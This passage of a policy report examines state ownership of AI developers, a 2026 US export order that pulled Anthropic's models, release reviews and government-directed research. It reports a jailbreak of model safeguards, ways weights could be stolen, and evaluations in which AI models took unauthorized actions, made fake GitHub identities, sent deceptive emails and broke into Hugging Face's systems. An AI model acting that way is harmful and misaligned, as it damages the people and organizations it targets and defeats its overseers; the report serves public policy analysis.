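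Chinese company records support this account. *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, traced 0.28% of DeepSeek to a national AI fund. The reported price and valuation imply the same stake. The fund paid about 980 million yuan, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). A luggage maker that had invested indirectly in DeepSeek published figures that imply a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*.

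The AI fund also appears to be the only outside investor with voting rights. The others had to put money into a partnership that Liang manages, give up voting rights and keep their stakes for five years. The fund invested directly, kept its voting rights and could sell at any time, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). The direct investment is well established, because the Wall Street Journal reported it separately. The evidence for the fund's voting rights is weaker, because it comes mainly from one outlet, The Information, whose report Reuters could not verify, and DeepSeek has never published the terms.

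Even if the report is right, a holder of 0.28% of the votes can't outvote a founder who holds over 80% of the company. Chinese company law does let direct shareholders inspect a company's accounts and the minutes of its meetings. The vote may matter more as a sign that Beijing could get terms that Tencent could not, even though Tencent invested about ten times as much.

State money played a much larger part in the second round. DeepSeek set out in July to raise up to 50 billion yuan. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that it paused the round later that month after posts about it spread online. By late October it had raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. According to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarizes The Information, state investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first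 round. They included the phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two investment banks. The AI fund added another 1 billion yuan.

The new investors put their money into a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek, according to registry data in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If state investors supplied 27% of that money, they indirectly own about 4.7% of the company. 郑 reports that the second-round investors have no votes either. The state's financial interest in DeepSeek therefore grew more than fifteenfold, while its voting power stayed close to zero.

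### State money several layers down

A state's stake in a developer can be hard to find when it is held indirectly. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, has thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. WireScreen traced each shareholder's owners, then the owners of those owners, and multiplied the percentages at each step. For example, if a city owns 20% of a fund that owns 10% of a developer, the city's indirect share is 2%. By this method, eighteen government bodies together own 18.1% of Moonshot's Chinese company. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4%, and a district office has the smallest, at 0.1%.

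WireScreen did the same for five leading Chinese developers. Its figures date from 6 August 2026, before DeepSeek's second round.

| Developer | Share traced to government bodies | Who controls the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28% | Its founder, with 81.6% of the shares |
| Moonshot AI | 18.1% | Its founder, with 51.8% |
| Zhipu | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Eight shareholders who act together, with 30.2% |
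| MiniMax | No figure given | Its founder, through shares with extra votes |
| StepFun | Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026, but their size is not yet on file | Unclear until the new share register is available |

Indirect investors can share in a company's profit without sharing control of it. The pension fund and the district office can't vote at Moonshot, because the funds they invested in hold the shares and the fund managers cast the votes. A pension fund may not even have chosen to invest in Moonshot. The eighteen bodies also answer to different levels of government, so adding up their percentages may overstate how coordinated they are.

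Beijing also restricts who else may own these companies. In April 2026, China's main planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, not to accept American capital without its permission, according to Lazarus. That gives the state a veto over American investment in companies where it may hold no direct shares.

### Foreign states as shareholders

Sovereign wealth funds from the Persian Gulf own stakes in several American developers. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. MGX is also a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

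These stakes have not made the developers compete on behalf of a Gulf state. The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic made no exception for citizens of the states whose funds had just invested in it. A US committee that reviews foreign investments can also block a stake, or set conditions on it, if the stake would give a foreign investor a board seat or access to unpublished technical information.

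Gulf states have not clearly sided with the United States either. In 2024 a venture fund owned by Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, invested in Zhipu, one of the five Chinese developers in the table. Investors who back both American and Chinese developers probably want good returns and access to the technology whichever country wins. The UAE also has reason to stay on good terms with Washington, because it needs American permission to import Nvidia's best chips.

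The funds could still affect the race through what they pay for and where. A developer that hopes for Gulf money in its next funding round may find it harder to refuse a request to build data centres in the Gulf. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a 2025 memo, later published by Wired, that taking Gulf investment would probably enrich "dictators", but that Anthropic needed the capital to stay at the frontier. A state fund might also keep investing for strategic reasons after private investors stop. This is untested, because the Gulf funds have so far invested alongside plenty of private money.

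### Would a regulator with shares favour speed?

A government that owns part of a developer loses money if its own safety rules delay a profitable model. DeHaven and others worry that this will make regulators lenient.

The government's direct loss from a safety delay would be small. If it owned 5% of OpenAI at the company's $852 billion valuation, and a delay reduced that value by 1%, the government's stake would lose $426 million. The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, or $426 million roughly every half hour. Even a 20% fall would cost it $8.5 billion, less than half a day's spending. OpenAI's other owners would lose $8.1 billion in the 1% case, and would have far more reason to lobby against the delay.

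Political incentives could outweigh these sums. The administration can boast of a $27 billion gain on its Intel stake and would not want to lose it. If a delay caused a share price to fall, the loss would be public and easy to blame on that decision, whereas nobody could point to an accident the delay had prevented. The effect could be stronger if a national AI fund paid dividends to voters, because they would then have a reason to resent a pause. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money, and candidates there campaign on its size.

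It also matters which officials hold the shares. The Commerce Department made the Intel deal and runs the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. If the department had owned 5% of Anthropic then, the same officials would have been responsible for both the stake's value and the order that threatened it. A separate fund with no voting rights and a fixed schedule for selling its shares would reduce that conflict, although the president would still be in charge of both the fund and the department.

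A president's own investments can create a more direct conflict of interest than a government stake. Trump's Nvidia holdings were worth between $6 million and $71 million in September 2026, according to a Washington Post estimate cited by IBTimes UK. The White House says that independent institutions manage his investments, and the disclosures don't show that he directed any trades.

The clearest test of how a government regulates a company it owns shares in comes from carmaking, and the result is ambiguous. The US government took a majority stake in General Motors in 2009. In 2010, federal safety regulators decided not to investigate GM cars whose airbags had failed to inflate. The cause turned out to be a faulty ignition switch, which GM's compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. But the regulators had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned no part of GM, so ownership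 may not explain why they repeated the mistake.

Owning shares in a developer probably does little to make officials favour speed if they can ignore the share price. The danger grows when they treat the price as a measure of their own success, as Trump has done with Intel, or when a developer's failure would embarrass them.

### Owners and the pace of the race

DeepSeek is the best case for trying the four tests, because the US government owns no part of a frontier developer. Profit doesn't set DeepSeek's pace and, as far as anyone can tell, neither does a government's goal. According to a source Jiang quotes, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. Some investors pressed him to find more ways to charge users. DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers run large models, which suits Beijing's aim of technological self-sufficiency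 but doesn't show that Beijing sets the company's schedule.

Private investors were still willing to fund DeepSeek when the state invested. State investors provided 27% of its second round, and without them the company would still have raised about 77 billion yuan, well above its original target of 50 billion. That estimate could be too high if some private investors joined because the state's involvement made the company look safe. Liang kept voting control, so any power Beijing has over DeepSeek's releases comes from its authority as a government rather than its shares.

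The US government's view of DeepSeek seems to depend little on who owns its shares. In March 2025, more than a year before any state fund had invested, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-controlled". The US government barred DeepSeek from federal agencies' systems on 20 October 2026, according to headlines in The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). Ten days later, news outlets reported that the state's share of DeepSeek's new funding had risen from 2% to 27%.

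## Security orders over models, staff and releases

An official with the right legal power can stop a developer from selling a model within hours, which a shareholder with a 10% stake usually can't do. In June 2026 US officials used such a power against Anthropic, then asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. Both companies complied. Whether this made anyone safer depends on which danger the officials were trying to prevent.

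### Three aims under one word

"Security" can mean at least three things when people talk about AI models:

- Keeping a model from thieves. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.
- Keeping a model from dangerous users. A criminal with an ordinary account could ask it for help with a cyberattack.
- Making the model itself behave safely. An AI agent might break into a computer that nobody told it to attack, even if its weights are secure and its user means no harm.

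A measure that serves one of these aims can harm another. If a developer bars foreign staff from its best model, foreign spies have fewer ways to reach it, but the developer also loses some of the people who look for faults in the model's behaviour. A filter that blocks questions about hacking stops some criminals, but also people trying to repair their own software.

When Fable 5 returned to the market, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. His wording adds to the confusion because AI researchers normally call a model aligned when it does what its developers intend, and a model could serve US interests without doing that.

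### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against cyberattack requests, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a particular product. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

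US export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, the Miami Herald reported.

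The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Checking people as they log in would not have been enough because, as Greenberg Traurig pointed out, other companies build models into their own software, and an automated agent may pass on requests from people the developer never sees. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that sent Fable 5 a message about every minute. He recorded that the model stopped working for him at 9:59 p.m. (Willison, 2026), less than five hours after the order.

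The legal basis was doubtful. Customers use Fable 5 remotely without receiving a copy, and export-control experts told the Miami Herald that the rules do not cover remote access. The rules could still apply if some of the model's answers were treated as controlled technology because they contained information needed to build a controlled product. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not their answers, according to an essay for the Harvard Law Review. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The department withdrew the order after less than three weeks, and the legal question remains open.

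### The disputed evidence

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. It found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could write the same exploit code. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If these results are right, the order did not keep this capability from China or anyone else.

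The tests were Anthropic's own, and the company had a strong interest in getting its models back. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders can't check whether it knew of something worse.

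Officials had a reasonable case for acting on a small flaw. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Anthropic considered the model behind its safeguards better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. If officials had waited for proof of a serious bypass, an attacker might have found one first. But Anthropic thinks no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to such bypasses, and it argued that recalling a model over a narrow one would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every developer (Anthropic).

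The practical question is how serious a bypass must be before a model comes off the market. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily others could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first point. The scale would be useful to governments too, but a developer scoring its own model has a reason to be lenient.

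Some observers thought the Pentagon dispute was the real reason for the order. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Others blamed Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) also quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company keeps presenting its product as a weapon, a government will eventually believe it. If other developers draw the same lesson, they may say less about what their models can do, which would leave officials and the public less able to judge the danger.

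### The terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. He wrote in his letter that the company had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

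The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents this as an exchange, in which Anthropic agreed to security commitments and the department dropped the licence requirement. Anthropic published four of them:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
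- It will tell officials quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help to write a voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic says that these build on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the order added.

The company also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter mistakenly flags more harmless programming requests, which Fable 5 hands to an older model. After the relaunch, users also complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. By Anthropic's account, many customers got a slightly worse product so that the company could block something that eight weaker models would also do.

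### The request to OpenAI

In late June the two White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials were concerned because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

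OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. It gave officials the names of proposed customers, and they responded with feedback. The company called its cooperation voluntary but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI's own tests suggested that the model had not yet reached the company's most dangerous category for hacking. The model found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one.

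*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reported that the White House cleared the model for launch on 9 July after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives.

Fable 5 was off the market for about 19 days. Approved organizations waited 14 days for Mythos 5. The general public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, counting from the start of the preview, but the request probably caused only part of that delay. OpenAI had said that people would spend two more weeks testing the model before its general launch. If OpenAI would have done this testing anyway, the request hardly delayed the launch.

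The days without access also harmed Anthropic more than OpenAI, because Anthropic had to withdraw a model that customers had begun to build into their products. OpenAI's customers had not yet used its model, so they did not depend on it.

### A voluntary review with an order behind it

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that was supposed to make such episodes more orderly. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of how good AI models are at cyber operations and a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as covered.

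The 30-day period comes before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", whom the government may help choose. A public launch can come later, so the total wait can exceed 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

The scheme selects models by their hacking ability, and Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that broader AI safety was not the scheme's main concern. A model that often deceived its users but was poor at hacking could fall outside it.

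Officials presented the finished scheme to leading companies in early August but did not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together its contents. The scheme reportedly covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. It apparently leaves out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. Companies are expected to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, when a reviewer can still ask for a better filter but it is late to ask for a different model.

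The June order says it does not authorize compulsory licensing of models. But when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, he used export law, so he didn't need the order's authority. A developer that now turns down a White House request knows officials may have another way to get what they want.

The two delays give a rough idea of when a developer would agree to a request. Suppose agreeing causes a 13-day delay, while refusing causes a 19-day delay if an order follows and no delay otherwise. A developer that cared only about delay would agree if it thought the chance of an order was above 68%. An order also carries the threat of criminal penalties and can cut off existing customers, so a much smaller chance could be enough. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result a "backdoor licensing regime".

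Fear of an order can't be the whole explanation in OpenAI's case. According to Axios's source, the company had begun working with officials on the release before Anthropic disabled its models. It may also have wanted the government's approval in case something later went wrong. Even so, if a scheme has secret criteria and no right of appeal, officials could use it to favour one company over another and no one could prove it.

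### The September accord and its deadlines

Of these measures, only the White House accord of 29 September is mainly about how models behave. Its six signatories promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have outsiders evaluate their controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

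The administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the task force's chair as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The table uses the White House statement, as reported by Reuters in CNA (2026). The last column is an interpretation.

| Commitment | Due | Strength | Who can check it |
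|---|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Promise | The company |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Promise | Anyone, if the company names the auditor |
| Announce a process for stopping models from accessing systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 | Promise | Anyone can see the announcement, but not how well the process works |
| Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Promise | Probably the auditor |
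| Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The companies "will aim to" | The company's own directors |

None of these commitments is legally binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding", and Faisal notes that there is no penalty for missing a date. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to anger a client. Auditors would be more independent if the task force chose them and received their reports directly.

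The promises could still have some legal effect, because a company that falsely told the public or its investors it had kept one could face a claim for deception. The Federal Trade Commission polices such deception, but Trump left it out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

The government has therefore used its strongest powers against misuse and relied on promises about how the models themselves behave. This is partly because existing law was written for exports, not for software that acts on its own. It may also reflect the government's priorities, since Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on AI safety.

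### What stricter secrecy would involve

Officials who feared a rival state more than hackers could go much further, and might start by requiring security clearances for staff. Before granting a clearance, the government investigates a person's past, finances and foreign contacts, which can take many months. A developer that needed clearances for its main research would lose much of its freedom to choose whom to hire.

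Clearances usually require US citizenship, whereas export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens. The difference matters in AI because a strict citizenship rule would exclude many of the field's best people. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States, though a degree doesn't reveal citizenship. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the industry, thought that even the June order might persuade Chinese-born researchers to go home, taking their knowledge with them.

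Protecting the weights is a more technical job. In a 2024 study for RAND, a research organization, Sella Nevo and colleagues described 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. The defences they propose include keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access to them. A developer can also limit how quickly data leaves its machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If a thief could send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, copying the model would take 23 days.

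The most extreme option would be to copy the rule for nuclear weapons data. Ordinary US classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so officials can't classify a private company's weights simply by declaring them secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

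The best-known test of the rule came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* wanted to print an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had used no secret documents. A judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material. No higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

Congress has passed no such rule for AI. If it did, a university researcher who discovered a new way around a model's safeguards might not be allowed to tell the model's developer. The boundary would also be hard to draw, because thousands of companies use the methods behind frontier models for ordinary products, whereas few people need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb.

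### More time, fewer reviewers

The best safety argument for secrecy is that it helps protect a model's weights. A thief gets a powerful model without paying to develop it and can remove its safeguards. Theft could also turn a comfortable lead into a close race, which is often more dangerous in the models discussed earlier. Developers under commercial pressure may spend less on protection than a government would want, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people.

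Delay can also help if people use the time well. The 19 days without Fable 5 produced a new filter and more government testing, although the flaw the filter addressed may have been trivial. Nobody has published the results of the GPT-5.6 tests.

The case against secrecy is that outsiders notice things that developers and their own governments miss. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Lutnick's order made no exception for such partners, so as written, the institute's foreign testers would have needed a licence to continue.

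In July, after the order had lapsed, the institute reported that during its cybersecurity evaluations, Mythos 5 had taken 17 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. But the US government had just let both companies proceed, and the classified cyber test was not designed to look for this kind of behaviour.

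A government can license trusted allies, as Lutnick did for the organizations on his list, and this would work if officials could do it quickly. But the exceptions came two weeks after the June order, and Axios reported that the sudden loss of the models had weakened allies' cyber capabilities in the meantime.

Rules that distinguish using a model from holding its weights would remove much of the conflict. A foreign tester can ask a model thousands of questions without being able to copy it, so developers could guard the weights tightly and still let many outsiders test the model's behaviour. Rivals can learn something by training their own models on the tested model's answers, but a developer can watch for the large number of queries this takes. The June order instead stopped ordinary foreign customers from using Fable 5 and did little to make the weights harder to steal.

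### Release and development

None of these measures limited training. Anthropic could keep developing other models while the controls were in force. Anthropic's *Newsroom* lists the launch of Claude Sonnet 5 directly below the news of Fable's return, but this is only weak evidence that work continued as normal. Anthropic's foreign staff had lost lawful access to the company's best model, which must have slowed those who relied on it for programming, but the company has not said by how much.

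Delaying a release slows development only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for the next model or by making investors nervous. Kahn suggested in June that investors might lose enthusiasm for Anthropic's share offering, but they apparently did not, given the size of the offering in November.

The August scheme could have a more direct effect, because the developer reportedly has to keep the model in a secure environment and limit its own employees' access during a review. If staff normally use their newest model to help build the next one, each review could slow that work by up to 30 days. Limiting access would also reduce the danger from models that companies use internally before anyone outside has checked them. But it might keep the developer's safety researchers away from the model when they most need to study it.

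Of the four tests, these orders affected decisions far more than the other three. The companies still set the pace of training and paid for it, but for a few weeks officials decided who could use two of the best models in the world. They used that power to slow releases, which a government would not do if it only wanted to win a race. But the June executive order refers to "global AI dominance", and officials who can delay a model out of caution can also approve one with little scrutiny because they fear a rival.

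Foreign governments may pay more attention to how the order separated Americans from everyone else, including close allies, and so treated a commercial product as a national asset. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* argues that this gives other countries a strong incentive to build their own frontier models.

Controls on release also do not cover the risks a model poses before it is released. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the incident to agents that had been testing an unreleased model since early May. Delaying the model's release would not have prevented the attack, because the model was still inside the company.

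## Government-directed research

A government that wants a particular result may direct the research itself, because an export order can take a model off the market but can't make anyone build a better one. Research is fully directed if the government chooses the goal, the deadline, and how much risk is acceptable.

A government that buys a finished model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, makes none of these choices. In an ordinary research grant, a scientist proposes a question and an agency such as the US National Science Foundation decides whether to fund the research. Many programmes fall in between, with officials publishing a list of problems and scientists proposing ways to solve them.

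### Who decides what

In a milestone contract, the government agrees a price for each step and pays when the company completes it. The company normally chooses its own methods and can withdraw if the work stops making sense.

A contractor-run laboratory belongs to the government, but a university or company employs the staff and manages the work. The US Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. The department can replace a contractor without moving the scientists or machines. It also covers contractors against claims from nuclear accidents, though it can cut their fees for poor performance.

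An agency that does research with its own staff doesn't need a company's consent and can keep the results secret. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, invented a form of encryption that now protects online payments. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, by which time academics had discovered the method independently.

| | Milestone contract | Contractor-run laboratory | Agency with its own staff |
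|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The state | The state, often on the laboratory's advice | The state |
| Method | The company | The laboratory's managers, within the state's rules | The agency |
| Deadline | Both sides agree on it | The state | The state |
| Acceptable risk | The company, except where the contract sets limits | The state sets limits and the contractor applies them | The agency, under whatever outside checks the law provides |
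| Cost of failure | The company, beyond what the state has already paid | Mostly the state | The state |

### The Manhattan Project

In 1942 the US Army took charge of the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. General Leslie Groves ran the project, which had cost about $2 billion by the end of the war. He hired companies and universities to do most of the work. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, where physicists designed the bomb. The government owned the plants and everything they made.

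DuPont took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs, partly because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. The government promised to cover its losses, including those from accidents. DuPont was still more cautious than many of the physicists, although the earlier example of a loan guarantee might suggest that a company protected from losses would be careless. It worried that the original site in Tennessee was too close to Knoxville, and Groves moved the main reactors to remote Hanford. DuPont also built the first reactor there with room for 2,004 fuel tubes, although the physicists' design needed only about 1,500.

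In September 1944, a by-product of the reaction unexpectedly shut the reactor down, and the engineers used the spare tubes to add enough fuel to overcome the effect. DuPont had added the tubes to guard against failure, not to protect people, but the case shows that a contractor with no money at stake can still be careful. DuPont had its reputation to protect, and it earned nothing extra by finishing early.

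Elsewhere the project accepted more risk to save time. A labour dispute delayed the building outside Chicago where Enrico Fermi's team planned to test the first reactor. Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago research, let Fermi build the reactor under the stands of the university's football field instead. Compton didn't ask the university's president because he expected a refusal.

At Hanford, demand for plutonium shortened the time used fuel stayed in storage before workers dissolved it. Half of the radioactive iodine in the fuel decays every eight days. Cutting the wait from 60 days to 40, for example, would leave almost six times as much iodine that could escape into the air.

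Groves wanted to test the first bomb before President Truman met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945. The test took place on 16 July, the day before the conference opened, after a thunderstorm delayed it by an hour and a half. The army had made plans to evacuate people living nearby but did not warn them. Five days later Stafford Warren, the project's chief doctor, advised Groves to hold any similar test at a site with nobody living within about 150 miles.

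People inside the project made these decisions, and secrecy excluded most people who might have objected. Secrecy also sometimes kept workers from knowing the dangers they faced. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that staff at a uranium plant were storing material without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had to insist that the army let him explain this to them.

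By the end of 1944, American investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else kept working. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, testified in 1954 that its staff had never worked harder to speed things up than after Germany surrendered. The goal had become ending the war with Japan. The United States had not started the project to beat the Soviet Union, an ally, to a bomb. Meanwhile, the Soviets were learning about the work from spies and starting their own project.

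For the Manhattan Project, the US government mostly built new plants and hired companies to run them. This was not nationalization, because the government did not take over any company. DuPont ran the Hanford plant until General Electric replaced it in 1946, and DuPont's shareholders continued to own the company and its other business. The army did take land from farmers, and a 1946 law gave the government a monopoly on producing bomb material, but there was no private bomb industry to take over. In AI, private companies already own the best models and employ the people who build them, which complicates proposals for an AI "Manhattan Project".

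### NASA's commercial cargo programme

NASA, the US space agency, needed a way to supply the International Space Station after the space shuttle's retirement. In 2006 it began paying companies to develop cargo spacecraft. It specified what they had to deliver and left the design to them. The companies owned their rockets and could sell launches to other customers.

NASA eventually paid SpaceX $396 million and Orbital Sciences $288 million, and each company put in a larger sum from other sources. Rocketplane Kistler, which NASA had also chosen, failed to raise enough private money, so NASA ended its agreement in 2007 after paying $32 million. NASA could impose this hard budget constraint more easily because it had another supplier.

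SpaceX's first cargo craft reached the International Space Station in May 2012, more than two years later than planned. NASA paid fixed sums for milestones, so SpaceX had to cover much of the cost of the delay. A company paid this way may be tempted to rush, because it isn't paid until it passes the next test. NASA reduced this pressure by adding $118 million to each company's agreement, mainly for extra testing.

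NASA also kept control of the risk that mattered most to it. The companies could take risks with their own rockets, but they had to show that each spacecraft could stop and retreat before NASA let it approach the station. A government could write a similar AI contract, paying for an independent safety evaluation as a milestone and keeping a veto over the most dangerous tests, while letting the developer decide how to train the model.

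### The Genesis Mission

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the White House order that created the mission in November 2025, says the United States is in "a race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable in urgency to the Manhattan Project. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, has also cited competition with China as a reason to move quickly, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026).

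The Genesis Mission's goals concern science, not building the most capable AI model. The Department of Energy (2025) promised to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Gil's more specific targets include reliable quantum computers by 2028 and commercial fusion plants in the 2030s, according to Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

The order required the energy secretary to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, which the president's science adviser could then expand. The department published 26 in February (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). Teams then proposed projects to address them, so the mission directs research by topic more than by method. The order set deadlines for officials, not AI companies, including 270 days to try to demonstrate a working platform that combines federal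 data, computing and AI tools.

The Energy Department presented the Genesis Mission platform in July, about a month early, though FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reported that the demonstration was a recorded video. The department also announced 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions, the largest of which was $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. In October it gave another $159 million to 12 larger projects, including a simulation of a fusion device and software to run particle accelerators, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These are mostly signs of activity, and a year is too short to tell whether science has become more productive.

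#### Who pays for it

Federal pledges to the Genesis Mission are now about twice as large as industry's, although early figures made the mission look mostly private. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports more than $5 billion from about 15 agencies and $2.5 billion from companies. The companies are contributing computing power and access to models, which may cost them less than the stated value. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*.

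It is unclear how much of the federal money is new. The White House's top science official said on the day of the July summit that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November would instead allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices.

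#### Does it direct frontier training?

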